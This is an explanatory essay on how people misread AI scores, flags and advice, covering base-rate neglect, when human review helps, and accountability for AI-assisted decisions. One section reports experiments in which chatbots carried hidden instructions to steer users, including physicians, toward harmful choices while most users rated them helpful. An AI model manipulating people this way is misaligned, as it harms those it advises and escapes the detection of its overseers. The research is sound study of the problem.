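# How people misread AI outputs, and what that means for accountability

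## AI outputs, the people who read them and what accountability means

Organisations use AI systems to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which scans a radiologist should look at again and which loan applications to refuse. In many of these cases, the system produces an output, such as a score or an alert, and a person, the reader, looks at it and decides what to do. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a benefits office. The provider is the organisation that developed the system and put it on the market. The affected person is the one the decision is about, who may never learn that a system played a part in it.

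Readers accept wrong AI outputs and reject right ones, sometimes because of what they already believed. When harm follows, the reader can blame the system, the deployer can blame the reader, and the provider can blame the way the deployer used its product. Judging between them takes clear terms and a little arithmetic, because a reader can act reasonably and still follow a wrong output, or check every output carefully and still make the results worse.

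### One decision, from output to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office has bought a fraud-detection system that compares each new claim with past ones and flags those that resemble past frauds. It flags a claim from a woman whose income changes from month to month. A caseworker opens the file, sees the flag, notices the irregular income and suspends her payments. She gets a letter announcing the suspension and asks for a review. A senior officer upholds the decision, and she appeals to a tribunal, which restores the payments four months later.

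People made choices at each stage. The provider chose the training data. Managers at the office set the threshold for flagging a claim and the number of files a caseworker must clear in a day. The caseworker treated the irregular income as support for the flag, but that income may have triggered the flag, in which case the file held one piece of evidence, not two. The senior officer could have started afresh from the payslips or just read the caseworker's note. By the time the case reaches the tribunal, the papers may not mention the flag.

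Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, gives a useful account of what it means for any of these people to be accountable to someone else. People often use "accountability" to praise officials who behave openly and fairly. *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement through which someone can call an actor to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

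The definition is narrow on purpose. Publishing a system's error rates makes a deployer transparent, but Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting claimants before buying the system does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Consequences need not be formal. Many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to impose sanctions, and a minister may lose office without any written rule requiring it. But some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information.

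For the suspended claim, the possible relations look like this:

| Step | Actor | What the actor could have to explain | Possible forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system | Provider | Training data, error rates, instructions for use | Deployer (under the contract), regulator, court |
| Setting it up | Deployer's managers | Threshold, caseloads, staff training | Auditor, regulator, elected representatives |
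| Reading the flag | Caseworker | What they checked besides the flag | Supervisor, professional body if there is one |
| Internal review | Senior officer | Whether they looked at the evidence afresh | Head of the office, ombudsman |
| Appeal | The office as a legal body | Grounds for the suspension | Tribunal |

The AI system has no row because an actor here is a person or an organisation that can owe an explanation and suffer a consequence. The woman is not listed as a forum either, because she can question the office but can't make it face consequences unless she can bring in someone with power over it.

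A forum facing this table meets what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: so many people contributed that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. He describes four ways around it. The forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, hold the person at the top responsible and leave them to deal with subordinates, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their actual contribution. Bovens thinks the third suits only small collegiate bodies and regards the last as morally the most adequate. But to judge individuals this way, the forum must be able to find out what each person contributed, and AI outputs make that harder. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses a parallel difficulty in job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant: if a candidate pastes in the task and sends back the reply,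 the score measures the AI. Similarly, if a caseworker suspends every flagged claim, their record of suspensions measures the AI's flagging.

Actors have the converse problem of many eyes, which means they answer to several forums that apply different standards. A caseworker who clears files fast enough to satisfy an efficiency audit may be unable to give a tribunal the reasons it requires.

### Kinds of output and their usual misreadings

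The explanation we can expect from a reader depends partly on what the screen showed. People often read a **score** as the probability that this person did the thing in question. Some scores are probabilities, but a fraud score of 80 may only mean that the claim ranks above 80% of other claims. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, at most 5% of the claims in the top fifth can be fraudulent, even if the system ranks perfectly, so most people who score 80 or above are honest.

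A label such as "high risk" or "match" usually means that a score passed a threshold. Readers overlook the threshold. Two nearly identical claims can get different labels because their scores fall on either side of it, and a manager who moves it changes how many people are labelled "high risk" even if nothing about them has changed.

Readers of a **ranked list** tend to look for the right answer among the candidates, though it may not be there. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides evidence from an experiment with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants saw the model's two best candidate answers and adopted the AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad, but not much. The list raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where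 the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. The questions were selected to be hard, and the gap between the adoption rates might be wider on easier ones.

Readers can mistake an **alert** for proof, and they can come to assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task with 100 events to notice. Half had a monitoring aid that announced all but six of the events, and they knew that the gauges were fully reliable but the aid was not. They missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. The aid still improved performance overall, with 88.7 correct responses across all 100 events against 83.7 without it.

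A chatbot typically gives written advice in finished prose, with reasons attached, and a reader can easily take its fluency as a sign that somebody checked the facts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such text can contain subtle errors, and that systems often produce answers that reflect a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. It also cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those the model suggested. When a chatbot summarises a case file, the reader also cannot see what the summary leaves out without opening the file.

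### How much a flag proves

Most of a system's fraud alerts can be wrong even when the system seems accurate. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 (1%) are fraudulent, and its system catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It will flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flags mark a fraud, so a caseworker who takes every flag as proof will be wrong in roughly five cases out of six.

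The flag is still informative. It raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 15%, while only ten of the 9,415 claims without a flag are fraudulent, roughly one in a thousand. That is a good reason to look at flagged files first, but a poor reason to stop anyone's payments. Investigating all 585 flagged claims would take some staff time, whereas suspending them would cut off payments to 495 honest people.

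The mistake is to confuse the share of frauds that get a flag (90%) with the share of flags that are frauds (15%). Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is to begin with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard medical example. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for this figure often answer 80%. A common remedy is to express the numbers as counts of people, as in the claims example.

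In terms of odds the calculation is short. The odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the two flagging rates:

(1 / 99) × (0.90 / 0.05) = 18 / 99

or two frauds for every eleven honest claims. The ratio of 18 describes the system, and the 1/99 describes the population in which the deployer uses it, so the same system can produce flags worth acting on in one office and mostly false alarms in another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-benefit programme, assumes that 80% of flags correspond to real errors. With the detection rates used above, that would require about 18% of cases to contain an error. The assumption may suit payment mistakes of every kind, which are commoner than fraud, but it is an assumption, and the simulation does not separately vary it. An office that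 carried the figure over to rare frauds would mislead its own staff.

Readers can also pick up a false base rate from the system itself. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart from lists of symptoms, after telling them that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants received advice from two models, one trained on balanced data and the other on data in which dengue was the most common illness. The second model's advice roughly doubled the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. As the trials went on, they chose dengue more often even before they saw the advice.

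### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other information, including one's own judgement. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. In a commission error, the reader acts on a wrong output, as when the caseworker suspends an honest claimant because of a flag. In an omission error, the reader misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the office pays one of the ten unflagged fraudulent claims even though the figures in the file plainly do not add up.

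In research on AI advice, over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. A general reluctance to use such advice is called algorithm aversion, and a decision to depart from the output is called an override. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

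Selective adherence means following AI advice when it fits what one already believes and setting it aside when it does not, so the same reader can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, connect this pattern with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports existing beliefs. Average rates of reliance can hide the pattern. For example, a caseworker who accepts flags against one group of claimants and dismisses flags against another may have an unremarkable overall acceptance rate.

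Over-reliance is hard to measure because researchers define it differently. Suppose a caseworker already thought a claim was fraudulent, the system flagged it, and the caseworker suspended it, but the claim was legitimate. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, the caseworker over-relied, because the final decision matched wrong advice. Under a newer view, the case does not count, because the caseworker might have done the same without the flag. Of the 22 studies in their review, ten use the traditional view, ten use the newer one and two use a third scheme, so two published rates of "over-reliance" may not measure the same thing. The newer measures require the reader to give an answer before seeing the AI's, which laboratories can arrange but most workplaces do not record.

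### When review helps

Deployers commonly present human review as a safeguard. Whether it improves accuracy depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reader corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the reader wrongly overturns. Then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term is the share of cases in which a right answer survives review, and the second is the share in which review corrects an error. If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reader who corrects 30% of its errors fixes 30 cases. If the same reader wrongly overturns 5% of its right answers, 45 correct decisions become wrong. That leaves 885 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.9 if the office had skipped the review. If the reader overturns only 2% of the right answers, 18 decisions become wrong and accuracy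 rises to 0.912.

Review beats the AI alone when the repairs outnumber the damage, that is, when (1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*, or

*c* / *o* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. More accurate systems therefore need more discerning reviewers, and a reviewer who improved the results before an upgrade can make them worse afterward, even if their judgment hasn't changed.

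The condition also depends on whether the reviewer is checking flagged or unflagged claims. In the fraud example, only 90 of the 585 flags are right, so *a* / (1 − *a*) is about 0.18 for flagged claims. Even a careless reviewer who released half of the real frauds would raise accuracy by clearing just over 9% of the honest claimants. Among the unflagged claims, the system is right 9,405 times and wrong ten times, so a reviewer would have to be some 940 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one to raise accuracy. Reviewing flags is easy to justify on these figures, but having staff recheck every unflagged claim is hard to justify unless a missed fraud does far more harm than a false accusation.

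Override rates alone reveal little about whether people are correcting an AI's errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Final accuracy is 100% if every override falls on an error, and 33% if every override falls on a right answer. A deployer that logs how often its staff override the system, but not how those cases turned out, cannot tell whether a reviewer is making decisions better or worse.

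Catching more AI errors does not always make decisions more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When wrong advice went against a person's first judgement, people rejected it in 80% of cases, but they were also unlikely to change their minds when the opposing advice was right. The paper compares this with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who answers independently breaks the tie. The tiebreakers rejected only 47% of wrong AI answers, but the procedure was more accurate overall because right AI answers were much more common than wrong ones and the tiebreakers tended to confirm them.

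Peh and colleagues summarise the experimental record as showing that people with AI do better on average than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. A provider and a critic can therefore each cite the comparison that supports their case. The formula is also limited because it gives all errors equal weight. In the fraud example, a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of the claims, compared with 95% for the system that catches nine frauds in ten. Where a wrongful suspension and a missed fraud do different amounts of harm, somebody at the deployer has to choose a weight for each term and be ready to defend it.

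### Reasonable deference and bias

Suppose now that nothing in the file helps the reader tell the AI's errors from its right answers. The reader can then only guess which answers to override, and will override right and wrong ones at the same rate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this does more harm than good, so the reader will be most accurate by accepting every answer. In 1,000 cases, 100 errors will then pass through, although the reader has made no mistake of judgement in any of them.

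Partial knowledge changes this less than one might hope. Suppose something odd in a file raises the chance of an AI error from 10% to 40%. If wrongly accepting an output and wrongly rejecting one do equal harm, following the AI is still the better bet, though it will be wrong in four out of ten such cases. The oddity does justify a further check if the check is easy or the decision is serious. So when an inquiry finds that a reader accepted a wrong output, it still has to determine what the reader could have noticed and how much time and effort that would have taken.

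Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a definition. They take the cases in which the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own and measure how often the person goes with the AI. They then compute how often an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would do so. Over-reliance means exceeding that benchmark, and under-reliance means falling short of it. They depart from the case-by-case usage because of a puzzle in the research. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet most of the loss comes from wrong advice that people accepted. Both were true of the reader in the first review example, who let 70 AI errors through and changed 45 right answers to wrong ones. Accepted errors made up most of the mistakes, but the reader would still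 have done better to accept everything.

The framework of Guo and colleagues also separates the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The distinction matters to deployers because telling readers how accurate the system is may correct how often they follow it but will not help them recognize when it is wrong. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes a similar approach to attention. It assigns a penalty to how operators in a flight simulation divide their monitoring between tasks and defines an optimum to compare them with.

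Following a wrong output can be reasonable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that it counts as bias only when contrary evidence was within reach, meaning that someone with the expertise the role calls for could have recognised the conflict by making a proper effort. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Evidence buried in a database that nobody has time to open does not count as within reach.

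Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the reader never looks at the evidence, which they treat as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the reader looks, sees that the evidence conflicts with the system's output, and follows the system anyway. Experiments point to mental shortcuts and misplaced trust as causes. One objection to the strong form is that readers who are unsure of their own view may be rational to prefer the system's. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data under-represent gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate. The example works because general accuracy is a weak reason to defer when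 the officer knows of a specific flaw. They are less convincing when they make the verdict depend on the decision turning out to be wrong. Whether the deference was reasonable depends on what the officer knew at the time, so repayment or default two years later does not change it.

Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude two situations that resemble automation bias. One is a workload that leaves no realistic time to check. The other is institutional pressure. They cite Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk, and American physicians who feared that departing from a prescription-monitoring system would mark them as overprescribers. These readers defer knowingly, so retraining them would not address the cause.

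If the payslips in the file explained the claimant's irregular income and the caseworker had time to read them, the caseworker has a commission error to account for. If the office allowed only four minutes a file, the more pressing questions are for the managers who set that limit.

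## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

When a caseworker suspends an honest claimant after a fraud flag, the benefits office usually can't tell whether the caseworker would have done the same without the flag. Experimenters can test this by taking cases with known answers, deciding in advance which ones will come with wrong advice, and comparing people who see that advice with people who see right advice or none. Researchers have done this since the 1990s with radiologists, pathologists, army cadets, students in flight simulators, and thousands of online workers. Wrong advice usually makes some people's answers worse, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. In some of the recent experiments, participants gave good advice too little weight.

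### Why the comparison group matters

To measure how much wrong AI advice affects people, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same cases without advice. Suppose radiologists misread 40% of the scans on which an AI gives wrong advice. If colleagues who see no advice misread 10% of the same scans, the advice accounts for 30 percentage points. If they misread 35%, it accounts for only 5, and the scans were hard to begin with. The second result is realistic, because a wrong suggestion only looks plausible on a difficult scan. Comparing wrong advice with right advice doesn't isolate the effect of wrong advice, since right advice may make people much more accurate than they are alone.

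Many experimenters ask people to answer, show them the advice and let them answer again. This reveals every change of mind, but giving a first answer may itself make people less likely to follow wrong advice. In an experiment with trainee teachers, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, those who judged first copied misleading advice in full in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice straight away. A caseworker who opens a file with the flag already on the screen also sees the advice straight away, so experiments that collect a first answer may understate how often she follows the flag when it is wrong.

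How the experimenter decides when the AI will be wrong also matters. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants guessed which of two countries had more people, and the AI always recommended the country they hadn't chosen. Its advice was wrong exactly when the participant was right. This design gives people many chances to change their minds, but it can't show whether they respond to an AI's accuracy, because the AI's accuracy depended entirely on the participants' own answers.

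Some experiments add a group that receives the same advice from a human. If people follow the human as often as the AI, they have a general tendency to take advice and are not especially inclined to follow machines.

### Attention, effort and anchoring

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why people accept wrong advice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the best-known one in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that people with several tasks pay less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling well. If they are right, people will miss more errors when they have other tasks to do and when the system has a good track record, and fewer when checking is their only job. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem among experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. Someone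 whose attention has lapsed can also look straight at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows.

A second explanation is that checking takes effort, and people do it when it seems worth the trouble. If that is right, they should accept more errors when checking or correcting takes longer, and fewer when a mistake would have consequences for them. Under this account, people may be paying full attention. The caseworker, for example, may see that the payslips deserve a look but decide she doesn't have time.

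The third is anchoring, the tendency of a number or suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. Researchers often model the final judgement as a weighted average:

final judgement = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice

A weight *w* of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The model predicts that people will move part of the way towards the advice, and further when it lies further from their own view. Giving advice some weight is sensible. If an adviser is well-intentioned, independent and about as good as the reader, averaging the two views is roughly the best policy. The problem arises when readers give bad advice much the same weight as good advice.

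These explanations can all be true at once, and time pressure should make the problem worse under any of them. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments that change one factor at a time, such as the effort a correction requires.

### Simulated cockpits and mammograms

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes flight-simulator research that Skitka also reported to NASA. Students with a monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who watched the gauges without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time. The comparison group makes the finding about missed events convincing, but the finding about wrong instructions has no such baseline, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.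 Participants were also steering while they monitored, which is consistent with divided attention as an explanation, but the experiment did not compare them with people who only monitored.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

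Experience helped, but even the veterans got more than half of these cases wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so it is unclear how many they would have got right alone. The sham AI was also wrong on almost a third of the images in the main set, an error rate few hospitals would knowingly accept.

### Physicians with the outcomes in front of them

In most of these experiments, the reader has to spot an error in a single case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let physicians learn from many cases. The 223 participants in two experiments treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were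 meaningless, since recovery rates were identical in the two groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well the drug worked from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

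The drug had no effect in the second experiment. Seven in ten patients recovered whether or not they took it, so the correct rating was zero. The 118 physicians rated it at 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others.

The physicians may have misjudged the drug's effect on the "highly sensitive" patients partly because they treated 89% of them. That left only about three of 30 untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. In the other group they left about 13 untreated, and their average rating was almost exactly right. But a shortage of untreated patients can't explain the error in the second experiment, in which physicians withheld the drug from about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients. Most of those untreated patients recovered anyway, yet the physicians still thought the drug moderately effective.

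Divided attention is a poor explanation here, because the physicians had one task and the outcome appeared on the screen, although keeping a mental tally did take effort. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that physicians learn to work within established classifications and that someone who knows nothing about a disease has good reason to defer to a system that knows about it. That could justify the early treatment decisions, but it is less convincing for the final ratings of the drug, because the physicians had just watched its results.

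The experiments can't show that the AI caused the mistakes, since no group worked without labels and none received the same labels from a human specialist. In an earlier version, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that nobody had attributed to an AI. The physicians' attitudes to AI also made no significant difference to how they treated patients. People may find it hard to unlearn a category they have been given.

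### The price of a correction

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested the effort account directly. The researchers asked 2,784 online participants to each check ten carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three figures were correct, whether participants who marked a figure as wrong also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. The *International AI Safety Report* cites the results as evidence of automation bias.

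Participants who had to supply a correction when they disagreed with the AI accepted more of its wrong suggestions. Only disagreeing required this extra work, so agreeing was quicker. Offering money for accuracy had no consistent effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people weigh effort against reward, although a small bonus may not have been worth a slow search through a table.

This finding matters for accountability because participants who let an error through may have noticed the wrong figure but not wanted the extra work of rejecting it. In many offices, accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason. A log of decisions would look the same whether or not the person noticed the error, but the remedy depends on which happened. People who miss errors may need training or a clearer display, while those who notice errors and let them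 pass may need a shorter rejection form.

Beck and colleagues had also surveyed the participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier. Attitude predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Vinas and colleagues found no significant link of this kind among physicians. The tasks may explain the difference, because a sceptic can check an emissions figure against the table in front of them, while a physician who doubts a label on an invented disease has nothing to look up and must gather evidence patient by patient.

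### Time pressure and experience in pathology

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable below a certain share. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

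The experts' average error fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side in line with a wrong prediction. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side in line with a correct prediction. Among these changes, the advice did slightly more harm than good to the decision that depended on the estimates, even though it reduced the average error.

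The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and this error was impossible, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. The figure may also include changes that the AI did not cause. Pathologists often disagree with one another about these images, and an expert who looks again after two weeks may give a different answer without any advice. The experiment can't separate such changes from those the AI caused, because the unaided round always came first and nobody did a second round alone.

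The results fit the anchoring model well. In their final estimates, experts gave an average weight of 0.55 to their earlier view and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. If an expert thinks that 20% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI predicts 40%, a weight of 0.44 on the AI's prediction gives a weighted average of 28.8%. The expert would then cross the 25% line despite rejecting the AI's number as far too high.

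Under the countdown, the weight given to the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgements in each condition, but the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19. These are few cases, and Rosbach and colleagues report only descriptive figures for them. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it. A countdown may also be a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the samples still waiting.

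More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen. Experts who had been confident without the AI relied on it slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. If a reader tells a forum that she was sure of her decision, the forum should therefore ask whether she became sure before or after she saw the output.

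### Advisers with a hidden aim

Chatbots can also argue for a wrong answer and reply to objections. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted a chatbot about hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. One group's chatbot was neutral. The second group's had secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and the third group's had those instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

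With the two misaligned advisers, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases. With the neutral adviser, the rate was 28% according to the preprint's results section and 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the misaligned advisers and 13% with the neutral one. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the published version, misalignment multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by five to eight. The list of tactics did not reliably add to the effect.

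In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants whose adviser had the hidden aim called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also had the tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A deployer that surveyed its staff about a system with a hidden aim would see high satisfaction and might learn nothing of the harm. However, 13% of participants in the hidden-aim group and 29% in the group with added tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted.

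Wrong advice from an AI can also mislead experts. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) asked 225 physicians to work through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to guide them to the correct option and one to steer them towards a harmful one. Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% under the second, and more experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and two suspected systematic steering.

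Neither experiment included people who decided alone. Both compared a misleading adviser with a helpful one, so the difference in results combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The misleading advisers were also meant to mislead, which makes both experiments a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, such as a fraud score that is wrong by accident and does not adapt to persuade a hesitant caseworker.

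An experiment that did have a no-advice group found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people made a donation decision with real incentives after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and reasons, but donations did not differ between the three groups. These chatbots had no secret target, and people may hold firmer views about giving money away than about fitness trackers. Still, the result shows that people can find an adviser convincing and not act on its advice.

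### Good advice that readers set aside

Distrusting an AI can do as much harm as trusting it too much, though the error is less visible. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

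The researchers looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between participants, the rates were 8% and 18%. What the researchers counted as rejecting right advice was far more common, at 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public. They conclude that reluctance to use good advice was the larger problem, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

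That conclusion probably overstates how reluctant the cadets were to take good advice. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. If the cadets really rejected it 229 times, they turned down almost nine in ten pieces of good advice. More likely, the 229 "rejections" include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to switch. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem.

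The cadets and the public differed in more than military training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason not to follow advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but it could reflect aptitude or motivation as well as military training. Both groups changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. The cadets, unlike the public, made a sensible distinction between well-tested and less-tested advisers. They switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing.

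Stronger evidence of under-reliance comes from Denmark. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and estimated again. For some, the result came from a dipstick, the cheap urine test they use routinely, and for others from an AI tool that they were told to assume had clinical approval. The researchers set the same accuracy for both tests, which would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one.

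Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result, although equally accurate results should have changed their estimates equally. About a third of those who saw the AI result largely ignored it, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result. Physicians who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but they prescribed much as their colleagues did.

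In a later part of the experiment, the researchers told some physicians that the AI's result already incorporated the dipstick result. These physicians still moved their estimates almost as much as colleagues who believed the two results were independent. They made the same mistake as the caseworker who counts an irregular income once in the file and again in the flag. This finding weakens one possible defence, that physicians discount the AI's result because it draws on the patient's medical history, some of which they have already read and taken into account.

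The physicians who did use the AI also responded too little to its negative results. With the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.80 / 0.40), while a negative result divides them by three (0.20 / 0.60). If a physician starts at 50%, the estimate should rise to 67% or fall to 25%. Physicians accounted for this difference with the dipstick, and they responded about correctly to positive AI results. Their weak response to negative AI results led them to prescribe antibiotics more often than they did after an equally informative negative dipstick. Physicians in the experiment by Huang and colleagues thus ignored the tool, counted its evidence twice or misjudged what its results meant. If a deployer trained them only to be more sceptical, they would ignore the tool even more.

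### What the experiments add up to

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. But they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains.

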